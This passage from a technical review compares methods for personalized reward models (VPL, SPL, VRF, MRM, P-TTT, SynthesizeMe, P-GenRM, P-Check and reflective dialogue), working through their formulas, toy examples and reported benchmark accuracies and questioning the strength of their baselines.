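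Even with only two weights, a few choices can be misleading. After nine such pairs, there is a 23% chance that Clara has picked B more often than A and looks more like David. After 51 pairs, the chance is about 4%. Fewer choices would be enough if the pairs divided people more sharply.

Weights that add up to 1 also limit how strong a preference the model can represent. For someone who cares only about brevity, the score gap is 0.8, so the model can't give A more than a 69% chance, even if that person picks it nine times in ten. Training can scale up the base scores, but this affects everyone, including people who choose less consistently.

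A more basic problem is that non-negative weights cannot reverse a base function's ranking of two replies. Suppose brevity is the only base function, and A's reward exceeds B's by 0.8 times the person's weight. Someone with a weight of 0.6 picks A 62% of the time. Someone who likes long replies as much as that person likes short ones should pick A 38% of the time, which requires a weight of −0.6. The lowest weight allowed is 0, which gives 50%. If the weights must also add up to 1, the single weight is 1 and everyone gets the same reward function.

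Adding warmth does not solve this, because David picks B for its warmth rather than its length. If two replies both score 0.5 on warmth but score 1.0 and 0.2 on brevity, David's model picks the shorter one 54% of the time. That figure can't fall below 50% while the weights are non-negative. To favor the longer reply, the model needs either negative weights or another base function that rises with length. Training can produce such a function only if enough people in the training data prefer long replies.

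PReF, which Shenfeld and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses a weighted sum. It starts the fit from a singular value decomposition, a standard way to compress a large table into a few patterns, and penalises large weights. PAL, by Chen and colleagues (2025), describes each person as a mix of a few prototypes and places them at an ideal point in a space of preferences. An ideal point can represent a preference for replies of about 150 words over shorter or longer ones, which a weighted sum can represent only if one of its base functions already peaks at that length. All three methods fit a new person by repeated small adjustments, which took 83 to 114 milliseconds per person in Lee and colleagues' tests.

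### A hidden vector inferred from the choices

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, does no fitting for a new person. A network called an encoder reads the person's comparisons and returns a vector z, and the reward model takes z as an extra input: r(x, y, z). The encoder expresses its uncertainty by returning a bell curve for each number in z, with a mean and a spread. Training maximises

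(average log-probability of the person's choices, given z) − β · KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution for this person, and p is a standard bell curve that is the same for everyone. The penalty discourages the encoder from moving q far from p on the basis of a few choices. This β is unrelated to the β that limits an agent's drift.

The encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by returning p for everybody. Then z contains no information, and the reward model becomes a shared reward. Statisticians call this posterior collapse. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that it happened to VPL on realistic text, and suggests two causes. The encoder has trouble compressing long, noisy comparisons into a useful z, and the reward model receives the full text of both replies, so it can predict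 many choices without z.

They diagnosed the problem by inventing a mirror-image person who makes the opposite choice every time. When VPL works, the mean of z changes sign for the mirror image and the spread stays the same. When it has collapsed, neither changes. Their repair, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), adds this pattern to the training objective as a penalty:

½ · [1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)] + η · ½ · [1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)]

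The penalty is zero when the two means μ point in opposite directions (cosine −1) and the two sets of log-variances ℓ point the same way (cosine 1). η, set to 0.1, controls how much the second part counts.

SPL also reshapes the bell curve into a more flexible distribution. The encoder produces another vector, c, which the system splits into a part that changes sign when the person's choices are reversed, (c − c_swap)/2, and a part that stays the same, (c + c_swap)/2. The first part shifts z and the second stretches it. The reward model then uses z to rescale its internal representation of each reply, and it still needs no fitting for a new person.

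Kim and Kim tested this on simulated people built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored replies on several qualities. Each simulated person always prefers the reply with the higher score on one quality, and supplies at most eight comparisons. In UF-P-2, each person values either helpfulness or honesty. UF-P-4 adds people who value instruction-following or truthfulness. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the shared reward predicted 57.4% of choices on UF-P-4, while VPL predicted 57.1% and SPL predicted 62.2%. On UF-P-2, the three predicted 62.6%, 62.7% and 63.7%, respectively. The shared reward used the same language models as the other two methods, but the paper lists one learning rate for all methods and doesn't describe a separate search for the shared reward's best settings.

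With a 3-billion-weight model on UF-P-4, SPL's lead over the shared reward fell from 4.5 points to 1.2 when each person supplied only two to four comparisons. VPL did not fully collapse in that test, since 31% of the numbers in z varied between people, but it still predicted no better than the shared reward. A hidden vector can therefore differ between people without helping to predict their choices. The value of the mirror-image penalty is uncertain, since removing it lowered the score by 3.0 points with the smaller model but only 0.1 with the larger one.

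### Weights with a margin of error

Lee and colleagues combine the two approaches in variational reward factorisation (VRF). They keep the weighted sum of base functions, but infer the weights with an encoder instead of fitting them. The encoder turns each comparison into a bell curve in a space of 64 dimensions. The location represents the person's taste and the variance shows how much that comparison leaves uncertain. The system then multiplies the curves together:

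μ_u = Σ(μ_i / σ_i²) / Σ(1 / σ_i²)

σ_u² = 1 / Σ(1 / σ_i²)

This average gives more weight to comparisons with lower variance. In one dimension, a comparison at 1 with a variance of 0.5 and another at 0 with a variance of 1 place the person at 0.67 with a variance of 0.33. The combined variance shrinks with every added comparison, even when the comparisons contradict each other. The estimate for someone with mixed tastes is therefore uncertain only if the encoder gives their individual comparisons large variances.

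Each base function has its own bell curve in the same space, and its weight falls with its distance from the person:

w_uk = exp(−d_uk² / τ) / Σ_j exp(−d_uj² / τ)

The squared distance d² is the average, across dimensions, of the squared differences in location and in spread, and τ controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest base function. A new person's weights take 0.6 milliseconds to compute after the language model has read the comparisons. Lee and colleagues estimate that this step would take under ten minutes for a million people, compared with more than 30 hours for PReF.

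During training, VRF divides the predicted reward gap by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² measures how much the base functions disagree about the pair. For Clara's choice between A and B, this lowers the probability of A from 62% to 61%. If the base scores were five times as far apart, the probability would fall from 92% to 74%. The division does not account for how little the system knows about the person, although Lee and colleagues present it as allowing for uncertainty. It shrinks the gap more for someone who cares about both brevity and warmth than for someone who cares about only one, however many choices the system has seen.

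The experiments compare VRF with a shared reward and reruns of the earlier methods on three datasets. In PersonalLLM, each simulated person scores eight replies with a random mix of ten existing reward models and prefers the highest-scoring reply to the lowest. In TL;DR, 40 annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. The version of PRISM used here has 1,246 people. The table gives held-out accuracy for unseen users.

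| | PersonalLLM (most varied people) | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices from each new person | 9 | 50 | about 10 |
| Shared reward | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

Lee and colleagues say they tuned every baseline, including the shared reward, by its original protocol. The earlier personal methods scored about the same as the shared reward or worse, and VPL scored below it on every dataset. PReF scored 94.4% on PersonalLLM for people in its training data but 81.1% for new people. Part of that drop may come from having less data on the new people, since the training people supplied 45 comparisons each. A formatting fault in LoRe's released code, covered in a later section, is another reason for caution about such comparisons of scores.

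VRF beats the shared reward by 4.6 points on the simulated people, 2.0 on TL;DR and 1.4 on PRISM. Across repeated runs on the two human datasets, the standard deviation was 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the gains there are modest.

Some of the gain may come from a better shared component. On PRISM, VRF's lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9%, when each new person supplied a single comparison. Lee and colleagues plausibly credit the patterns that VRF learns from other people, but an advantage that is largest when the system has the least data on someone is unlikely to come from inferring that person's preferences better. Removing the discount from the loss lowered VRF's average accuracy on PRISM, over training people and new people, to 58.2%, below the shared reward's 60.1%. Giving everyone the same average weights would help separate these effects, but the paper's ablations, which remove one component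 at a time, don't include such a run.

VRF's probabilities were also more realistic on PRISM, where calibration error, the average difference between predicted and actual choice frequencies, fell from 0.084 to 0.027. Calibration matters for training an agent because the best policy depends on the size of the reward gaps. But dividing all of a shared reward's gaps by a suitable constant might achieve much of the same improvement. VRF's calibration was also slightly worse on one of the two TL;DR settings.

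### A starting point learned for fast adaptation

Fitting someone's weights from scratch treats every set of weights as equally plausible at the start. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, instead learn a set of starting weights w₀ from other people and move a new person's weights a short way from there. They call the method Meta Reward Modeling (MRM):

w_u = w₀ − α · (gradient of the person's loss at w₀)

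The loss is the negative log-probability of the person's choices under the Bradley–Terry model, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose Clara's weights on brevity and warmth start at (0.5, 0.5), which makes her equally likely to pick reply A or reply B. Before scaling by α, each choice of A adds 0.4 to the update for brevity and subtracts 0.4 from the update for warmth. After three choices of A, one step with α = 0.25 moves her weights to (0.8, 0.2). If she had picked A twice and B once, they would move only to (0.6, 0.4). MRM allows negative weights, so it can represent opposite tastes on a single dimension.

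The engineers need starting weights, w₀, and base functions that make one step useful. They use 10% of each training person's choices to take the step and the other 90% to check the result. They then adjust w₀ and the base functions until the weights after the step predict that 90% well. They do this to prepare the model for a new person.

MRM also gives more weight to people whose choices it predicts badly. It multiplies each person's loss L by 1 / (1 + exp(−(L − τ)/γ)), with τ set at the median loss and γ at 0.5. A loss 0.5 above the median gets a weight of 0.73, and a loss 0.5 below it gets 0.27.

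Cai and colleagues tested MRM on 1,287 people in PRISM and on the 40 TL;DR annotators. They used half of each PRISM person's data for fitting, which was about three conversations for a new person, and 50 comparisons from each new TL;DR annotator. All the trained models in the table take their input from a reward model called Skywork, which other researchers had already trained on general preference data.

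| Accuracy for unseen users | PRISM | TL;DR, 100 choices per training person | TL;DR, 150 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| MRM, first version of Skywork | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| MRM, second version of Skywork | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

The shared reward is a strong baseline, since training it on PRISM raised accuracy by almost five points over Skywork alone. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier personal methods barely improved on it, if at all. They claim a statistically significant gain for MRM only when it uses the second version of Skywork, but the baselines mostly used the first. The second version is slightly better even without further training, so part of the claimed gain comes from better inputs. With the same inputs, MRM beats the shared reward by 0.7 points on PRISM and by 1.2 to 1.3 points on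 TL;DR.

The ablations show that the shared starting point matters more than the number of base functions. When Cai and colleagues fitted each person's weights independently, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, lower than with the shared reward. Using more than two base functions brought no noticeable gain. None of the ablations tests w₀ before it is adapted to each person, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from that adaptation.

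That step may be very small. According to the paper, both stages of training use Adam, an optimiser whose first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. On PRISM the learning rate was 0.001, so if the optimiser starts afresh for each person, one step changes each of the two weights by about 0.001. The gaps in the two base scores would then have to add up to about 100 for the step to move a reward gap by even 0.1. But Cai and colleagues find that accuracy rises when more of a person's choices are used, so the step presumably has some effect.

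The effect of giving extra weight to badly predicted people is also hard to assess. On PRISM, accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new people was 37.9% with the extra weight and 37.2% without it. But if every person had a true accuracy of 65% and nine test choices, about the number in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM, the worst tenth would average 37% by chance alone. Some people whose preferences seem hard to learn may therefore just have an unlucky sample of test choices.

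### Updates within a forward pass

A system can also put a person's earlier comparisons in the reward model's prompt and have the model infer the person's preferences from them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether such models' predictions depend on which reply the person chose. For predictions that were correct, they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the person's history and ran the models again. On average, only 14% of the predictions changed, even though the new history described someone with opposite tastes.

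Their alternative, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), writes the history into some of the model's weights. When the model reads a reply, one of its layers produces a vector k at the last token. The layer multiplies k by a matrix W to get its output. For each past comparison, P-TTT changes the matrix:

W ← W + η · v · (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

The vector v points in a direction that raises the final reward, and η is the step size. After all the updates, the layer's output for a new reply is

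W_u k = W₀k + η · v · Σ_i (k_chosen,i − k_rejected,i) · k

Each past comparison therefore raises a new reply's reward according to how much more that reply resembles the one the person chose than the one they rejected.

In the earlier example, let k hold a reply's brevity and warmth scores. If Clara chose A over B, then k_chosen − k_rejected is (0.8, −0.8). Before multiplying by a constant, the correction for a new reply with 0.9 for brevity and 0.4 for warmth is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.40, and the correction for a reply with these scores swapped is −0.40. If Clara had chosen B, both corrections would change sign. Wang and colleagues prove, in a simplified analysis of a single block of the model, that reversing every label reverses the whole correction.

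The model computes these updates as it processes the history, without the backward pass that ordinary training needs. It applies them in every sixth layer, then scores new replies without the history in its prompt. In the paper's speed test, this was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as keeping the comparisons in the prompt and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning for each person. Because v is the same for everyone, the formula implies that a system could store a person's correction as one vector per adapted layer.

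MRM's update uses the Bradley–Terry loss, so a choice that the model already predicts confidently hardly changes the weights. P-TTT's correction does not depend on what the model already predicts, so in the single-layer analysis forty similar choices shift the reward four times as far as ten. Training adapts the model to histories of the length it has seen. For someone with a much longer history, the reward gaps might become too large, and an agent trained on them would exaggerate the person's tastes.

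Wang and colleagues tested P-TTT on simulated people, each with a few past comparisons. They used two small language models, with about half a billion and one billion weights. These results are for the larger one.

| Held-out accuracy | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Comparisons in the prompt | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| SPL | 50.6% | 59.2% | 50.1% |
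| MRM | 70.7% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| P-TTT | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

The shared reward is at chance on two of the three datasets. It did much better in other researchers' tests on datasets with the same names, reaching 62% on UF-P-2 in Kim and Kim's tests and 90% on PersonalLLM in Lee and colleagues'. Poor training could explain the difference, although Wang and colleagues say they tuned every baseline. More likely, the simulated people disagree about the pairs in Wang and colleagues' test sets. If equal numbers of people prefer each reply, no shared reward can beat 50%. P-TTT's 25-point lead on UF-P-2 would then show how well it predicts contested choices, but not how much it improves predictions for the ordinary mix of replies, most of which people may agree about.

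High accuracy on such a test requires information about the person, but that information could still be a shortcut, such as the topics of their past questions. The label test makes this less likely for P-TTT, because swapping the labels changed 78% of its correct predictions. Together, these results are good evidence that P-TTT learns from which responses simulated people chose. Wang and colleagues did not test it on real people, who are less consistent. SPL beat the shared reward by only 0.7 points on UF-P-4, far less than in its own paper, though this test used a smaller language model.

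### People unlike anyone in the training data

In these studies, "unseen" people are those whose choices were not in the training data, but they come from the same pool as the training people. In the most varied version of PersonalLLM, each person's random mix of ten reward models gives almost all its weight to one model, so roughly 100 of the 1,000 training people have nearly the same preferences as any new person. In UF-P-4, everyone belongs to one of four types. Lee and colleagues found that new people in PRISM were spread over the base functions in much the same way as training people. They took this as a sign that the functions generalise, but a random split would produce the same pattern.

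A stricter test would leave out a whole type of person, for example by training on UF-P-4 without anyone who values truthfulness and then testing on people who do. None of these evaluations does this, so we have to work out from the formulas what would happen to someone with unusual tastes.

With LoRe's non-negative weights, such a person's reward function can only be a mix of the existing base functions. If every base function scores reply A above reply B, the model must predict that the person prefers A, no matter how often they choose B. More comparisons cannot correct this, because the base functions are frozen.

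VRF has the same limit and may also be too confident. Suppose two base functions sit at 0 and 1 on a line, with equal spreads and τ = 1. A person at 0.5 gets equal weights. A person at 3, far from both, has squared distances of 9 and 4, so the nearer function gets 99.3% of the weight. Uncertainty about this person does not make the weights more even, because it adds the same amount to both squared distances and cancels out. VRF's training only weakly penalises encoders that place people far from the base functions.

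VPL can give an unusual person an unusual z, but the reward model hasn't been trained on that z, so its scores there could be almost anything. For each person in the training data, SPL also sets aside a z for someone who would make the opposite choices. But its reward model is trained only on real choices, so its scores at that z may be unreliable unless some real people have a similar z.

MRM is more conservative. Its single step leaves an unusual person's weights close to w₀, so their reward stays close to a shared one until they supply more choices or the engineers allow more steps. This avoids large errors, but it serves the people who most need a personal reward little better than a shared reward would.

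P-TTT depends least on finding similar people, since it compares each new reply with the person's own past choices. It still relies on other people's data to determine which qualities it can distinguish. If the vectors k don't separate replies by the quality that matters to this person, the person's chosen and rejected replies have similar vectors and the correction is close to zero.

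## Reward models that read an account of the person

The reward models in the previous section store a person's taste as numbers, so they can represent only the tastes that their base functions or hidden vectors allow. A written account is less restricted. A language model can apply "Ana wants the caveats first and dislikes bullet points" even if it describes nobody in the training data. A developer puts the account in the model's prompt with a question and two replies, and asks which reply Ana would prefer. Researchers call a language model in this role an LLM judge.

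The judge's answer can serve as a reward. If the judge gives the first reply an 80% chance of being Ana's choice, the Bradley–Terry model converts this into a difference of 1.39 between the two replies' rewards. Many judges instead score each reply separately, for example from 1 to 10. Neither method requires fitting weights for Ana, but the quality of the reward is limited by the account and by how well the judge uses it.

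### Explaining past choices

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, have a language model write the account from a person's past choices. At first the model sees only a question and two replies. It reasons about which reply the person might prefer and picks one, and the system discards the reasoning if the pick is wrong. The system does this ten times on random subsets of the person's choices, then keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict the person's held-out choices.

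The model writes a persona summary from these explanations. It then repeats the first step with the persona in its prompt. The system keeps the worked examples (past choices with explanations) that best predict the held-back choices, and the judge receives the persona and these examples.

One choice doesn't show whether a person liked a reply's content, length or tone. The check is meant to solve this problem, but a few held-back choices are a weak test. If there are three, and the explanations are so worthless that predictions based on them are coin flips, one set of explanations still has a 1 in 8 chance of predicting all three correctly. With ten independent sets, the chance that at least one does so is 74%.

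Ryan and colleagues tested the method on PersonalRewardBench, which they built from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models. They kept people with at least five comparisons, used GPT-4o-mini to select questions on which people's tastes might differ, and kept only pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed. The median person has 7 comparisons in the Arena part and 22 in the PRISM part. The filtering removes many easy pairs, so accuracy is probably lower on this benchmark than on ordinary conversations. The columns below give results for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights.

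| Held-out accuracy | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with no personal information | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Judge with persona | 59.2% | 53.7% | 55.0% | 53.8% |
| Judge with worked examples | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Judge with both | 61.6% | 62.0% | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| Shared reward | 68.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Shared reward model with both | 69.7% | 72.2% | 62.7% | 63.4% |

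The larger model did slightly worse with the persona alone than with no personal information, and all of its gain came from the worked examples. The persona helped the smaller model, which used persona-writing instructions that Ryan and colleagues had optimised with the larger model. The margin of error for the judges is about 4 points on Arena and 1.2 on PRISM.

The shared reward beat the best judge by 6 to 10 points in every column. It had the advantage of training on thousands of choices, including the test users' own earlier ones, but had no information about who was choosing. Giving it the personas and worked examples made no clear difference. Ryan and colleagues call the shared reward a strong baseline and recommend their method mainly for judges that developers use without further training.

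They also checked the personas against what people had asked for. When joining PRISM, each participant wrote a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona and request were a strong match. For personas written by the 70B model, it found a strong match in 56.1% of pairs from the same participant and 46–47% of random pairs. The personas therefore contain some information about the people they describe, but much of their content would suit almost anyone. In the Arena data, 93 personas mentioned analytical depth, 82 structured information and 73 accuracy, while only 8 mentioned humour.

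### Criteria written for each question

A single persona may be too static, because the same person might want brief replies while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *P-GenRM*. Their reward model writes a new account of the person for every question. It reads three of the person's past choices, plus any wishes they have stated, and produces an "evaluation chain": a description of the person in this situation, a list of weighted criteria, and a score for each reply.

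In one of their examples, the same person asks for music and then asks whether people are responsible for immoral actions. The second chain adds a criterion for exploring several viewpoints, worth 15 of the 100 points. But helpfulness, accuracy and fluency, which nearly everyone wants, account for 65 points in the first chain and 75 in the second.

Training has three stages. In the first, OpenAI's o3 writes chains from people's choices and stated wishes, and a Llama model learns to imitate the ones that favour the right reply. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with the stated wishes hidden. Each chain earns 1 point if it scores the chosen reply higher, plus up to 0.5 for how well it covers the hidden wishes, as judged by another language model. A chain that covers 60% of the wishes therefore earns 1.3 if it picks the right reply and 0.3 if it doesn't. The final stage drops the reward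 for coverage and adds more pairs that are hard to judge.

When the model is in use, the system can write several chains from the person's own history and average their scores. It can also score the replies using the histories of similar people. To find them, it sorts everyone into 50 groups by the text of their inferred preferences and picks the closest people in the same group. The final score is the average from the person's own chains plus the average from the similar people's chains, so the two averages count equally however many chains are in each.

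| Held-out accuracy, 8B model | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one chain | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 8 chains from the person's own history | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| 8 chains from similar people's histories | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| 4 own and 4 borrowed | 73.7% | 66.2% |
| 32 own | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 own and 8 borrowed | 75.9% | 68.1% |

Borrowing other people's histories adds little when the total number of chains is similar. With eight chains in each case, accuracy is higher with the person's own history than with other people's, by 6.7 points on Arena and 8.1 on PRISM, even though the system chose those people for their similarity. This is good evidence that P-GenRM uses the person's history, but the gap is larger than the benefit of having one. On PRISM, the person's own history raised accuracy only 2.5 points above the shared reward, while someone else's lowered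 it by 5.6. Some of the gap may also come from shared topics, because PRISM participants often made several choices within one conversation.

The reason P-GenRM beats the shared reward is less clear. Without reinforcement learning, it scored 66.8% on Arena and 57.1% on PRISM, no better than the shared reward on either. Most of the later gain on PRISM came from training on which reply people chose, which could teach the model preferences that people share as well as how to interpret a person's history. Training the same model without any history would separate these two effects, but Zhang and colleagues don't report doing this.

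The nearest evidence is a test on Arena that varied the number of past choices given to the model. Accuracy was 59.8% with one choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. This suggests that the history matters a great deal. However, the model with one past choice scored 7 points below the shared reward, which is odd because it could still learn what people generally like.

Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on questions from another dataset, LaMP-QA, where it ranked six language models by their replies. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.638 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model. This lead means little, because with only six models to rank, the correlation can change only in coarse steps. P-GenRM was one step ahead in two of the three subject areas and one step behind in the other.

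They then used P-GenRM to train a dialogue agent based on the 8B Llama model. In one version, P-GenRM picked the better of two replies, and they trained the agent on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method by Rafailov and colleagues that needs no separate reward model during training. In the other, P-GenRM scored replies during reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how well each agent's replies suited the person, from 1 to 5. The agent averaged 2.95 before this training, 3.32 after DPO and 3.35 after reinforcement learning. Models with 70 and 72 billion weights averaged 3.16 and 3.21 without this training.

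These results show that P-GenRM is a useful training signal, but they don't show that the agent follows individual people's preferences. Replies that are better for everyone would probably also get higher ratings from the three judges, and Zhang and colleagues did not train an agent on the shared reward or on other people's histories for comparison.

### A checklist that discounts common wishes

*P-CHECK* (Seo and Lee, 2026) is designed to remove such common qualities from the account. GPT-4o-mini first summarizes the person's preferences from their history. For each past choice in the training data, a language model lists criteria that the chosen reply meets and the rejected one does not. The system then finds the three people whose tastes seem most distant from this person's, generates replies to the same question for them, and uses a model to score every reply from 1 to 10 on each criterion.

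A criterion gets a high weight if removing it brings the other replies' scores closer to the chosen reply's. Suppose the chosen reply scores 9 for concrete examples and 9 for politeness, and the other replies average 3 and 9. The ratio of their total to the chosen reply's is 12/18, or 0.67. Without the examples criterion, the ratio rises by 0.33 to 9/9, or 1, and this rise is the criterion's saliency. Without politeness, the ratio falls to 3/9, so politeness gets no weight.

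The system turns the weights into three labels, "essential", "important" and "optional", which count 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 in the final score, so politeness would still count a little. A 3B Llama model learns to write the labelled checklist from the summary and the question alone, and an ordinary LLM judge scores new replies against that checklist.

Seo and Lee trained this model only on PRISM and tested it on new people from PRISM, Arena and BESPOKE. BESPOKE is a benchmark with rated replies and users' chat and search histories.

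| Held-out accuracy, 8B judge | PRISM | Arena | BESPOKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with no checklist | 52.8% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Judge with free-form reasoning about the person | 55.5% | 55.8% | 61.4% |
| Reward model with SynthesizeMe personas | 62.7% | 56.4% | 50.5% |
| P-Check | 65.1% | 61.6% | 75.5% |
| P-Check without other people's replies | 63.5% | 59.6% | 72.2% |
| P-Check without weights | 60.0% | 58.5% | 66.7% |

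The free-form reasoning comes from a model trained on the same summaries and choices, so the checklist format seems to help. The weights add 3 to 9 points, and the replies written for distant people add about 2 or 3.

Seo and Lee report an average relative improvement of 19.6% over the plain judge, or about 10 percentage points. The plain judge is a weak baseline, and they don't include a shared reward model without personas. In Ryan and colleagues' experiments, such a model based on an 8B Llama model scored 64.3% on the PRISM part of the same benchmark, 0.8 points below P-Check. Changing the numbers assigned to the three labels also varied P-Check's test accuracy on PRISM from 61.1% to 65.2%, although Seo and Lee chose their numbers on separate validation data.

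P-Check also improved replies to BESPOKE questions. When P-Check chose the best of ten replies from an 8B Llama model, the benchmark's own score rose from 51.6 to 59.8, compared with 54.9 when free-form reasoning guided the choice. Training the agent by DPO on P-Check's choices raised the score to 61.2, compared with 56.6 for the free-form version. Like P-GenRM, P-Check did not test an agent trained on a shared reward or on another person's checklist.

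### A dialogue that helps people form a view

All these methods treat a person's choices as evidence of preferences they already have. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) draws on psychological research suggesting that people often construct preferences when they face an unfamiliar question. Its system therefore helps people work out what they want before it predicts their judgements.

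Their first study used a simulated farm, a 6 by 6 grid with four orchards, each owned by a different agent. Participants judged whether the blue agent behaved "respectfully" while collecting apples and garbage. The system groups recorded runs by similarity and shows the person a typical run from each group. The person says whether the agent was respectful and explains why. The system then uses the language model GPT-3.5 to guess which features the person is using, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and to suggest others they might consider. The person responds to both, and judges the runs again if their view has changed.

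Next, the language model predicts the person's judgement of runs they haven't seen. The system picks the run with the least certain prediction, asks the person to judge and explain it, and adds the answer to the conversation. This can repeat until uncertainty falls below a threshold, but the studies allowed only one round to save time. The system then puts the full transcript in the prompt of the language model that serves as the reward model. For each new run, the reward model compares the probabilities of the words "respectful" and "disrespectful".

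Twenty-one people from the University of Waterloo talked to the system for 16 minutes on average, then labelled 50 runs. Seven of them repeated the reflection stage. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in dilemmas from the *Moral Machine*, where any action may harm someone. The table gives ordinary accuracy for the car and balanced accuracy for the farm, which is the average of the accuracy on respectful runs and the accuracy on disrespectful runs.

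| | Farm | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Same kind of model, with examples and explanations but no reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Reflection added 9 points in the farm study (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and 12 on the car dilemmas (4 to 27). But in the car study, small networks did better than the dialogue, whether they used one person's labels or everyone's. People also agreed with one another more in that study. Blair and colleagues conclude that their method suits cases where people differ and have supplied little data.

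In the farm study, participants' labels agreed more often than chance would produce, so a good shared reward model should beat 50%. The pooled network's 48% probably reflects the limits of a network with 32 hidden units rather than of shared rewards in general. A fairer test would give the language model another participant's transcript, to show how much of the 68% depends on having the right person's transcript.

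The dialogue may also have changed the preferences it was meant to elicit. In interviews, several participants said the system's suggestions had led them to revise or extend their idea of respect. They labelled the test runs after the conversation. If the system suggested that collecting garbage shows respect and a participant agreed, that idea would appear in both the transcript and the test labels. The comparison model had to predict the same labels without the part of the conversation in which people formed those views, so some of the 9-point gain may come from influencing participants' preferences rather than eliciting them better.

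Blair and colleagues aim partly to help people revise their views. Whether this benefits the person depends on whether they would still hold the new view later, or would have reached it with different suggestions. Collecting labels before the dialogue and again some weeks afterwards would help answer this, but the studies collected them only once.

### Reading and correcting the account

A person can read an account that says they "value scientific evidence" and object if it's wrong, which they can't do with a vector of 64 numbers. Different models can also use the same account. Ryan and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could use personas and examples written by a Llama model with only 3 billion weights.

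People can write part of the account themselves. In a preliminary test by Zhang and colleagues on 15% of the PRISM data, a sentence or two from the person improved o3's predictions about as much as a persona inferred from their history. The model correctly predicted 62.4% of choices with no information about the person, 64.0% when it first inferred a persona, and 64.2% when it read the person's own statement of how an AI should behave. Combining the persona and the statement with the person's ratings of qualities such as factuality and creativity gave 66.2%.

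People did not correct the accounts of themselves in any of the tests of SynthesizeMe, P-GenRM or P-Check. Corrections also might not change the judge's decisions. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues reversed the choices in a reward model's prompt, the model's correct predictions seldom changed.

### Errors in the account and in the judge

Language models often fill gaps in an account with stereotypes. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) separates claims based on what the user said from claims that a model inferred from a stereotype or made up. In one of its examples, a model concluded from a user's job as a software engineer that their apartment had "a modern and functional design". It also concluded from the user's rock climbing and cat that they wanted to meet someone who shared their passion for adventure. A judge that reads such a profile cannot distinguish these claims from the true ones.

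Adding demographic facts to the prompt helps little. In Ryan and colleagues' tests on PRISM, the 70B judge scored 53.9% with these facts, slightly below its score without them, although the smaller judges improved by 1 to 3 points. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) warns that a demographic profile could move a judge's decisions away from the real judgements of the group the profile names.

An account can also be accurate but irrelevant to the question. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes a home full of people and asks what to buy for a moody cat. Seo and Lee describe a case in which P-Check chose the wrong reply because it applied a user's usual preference for factual answers to a question about whether animals go to heaven or hell. The user preferred a reply saying that they go to a happy place. P-Check wrote two "essential" criteria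 requiring scientific consensus and empirical evidence, and chose a reply that declined to take a view.

With the paper's scores and weights, the preferred reply gets 8.5 points and the other reply gets 20.1. Removing the two invented criteria leaves 2.5 and 6.1, so P-Check would still choose wrongly. The remaining criteria reward a neutral tone, clear structure and acknowledgement of different beliefs, qualities a typical AI developer might want in any answer about religion.

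The judge's own preferences can decide the outcome even when the account of the person is sound. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) found that when a persona leaves a value unstated, models use defaults that differ between models. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) studied design preferences and found that simulated people with detailed profiles had much the same preferences as those with none.

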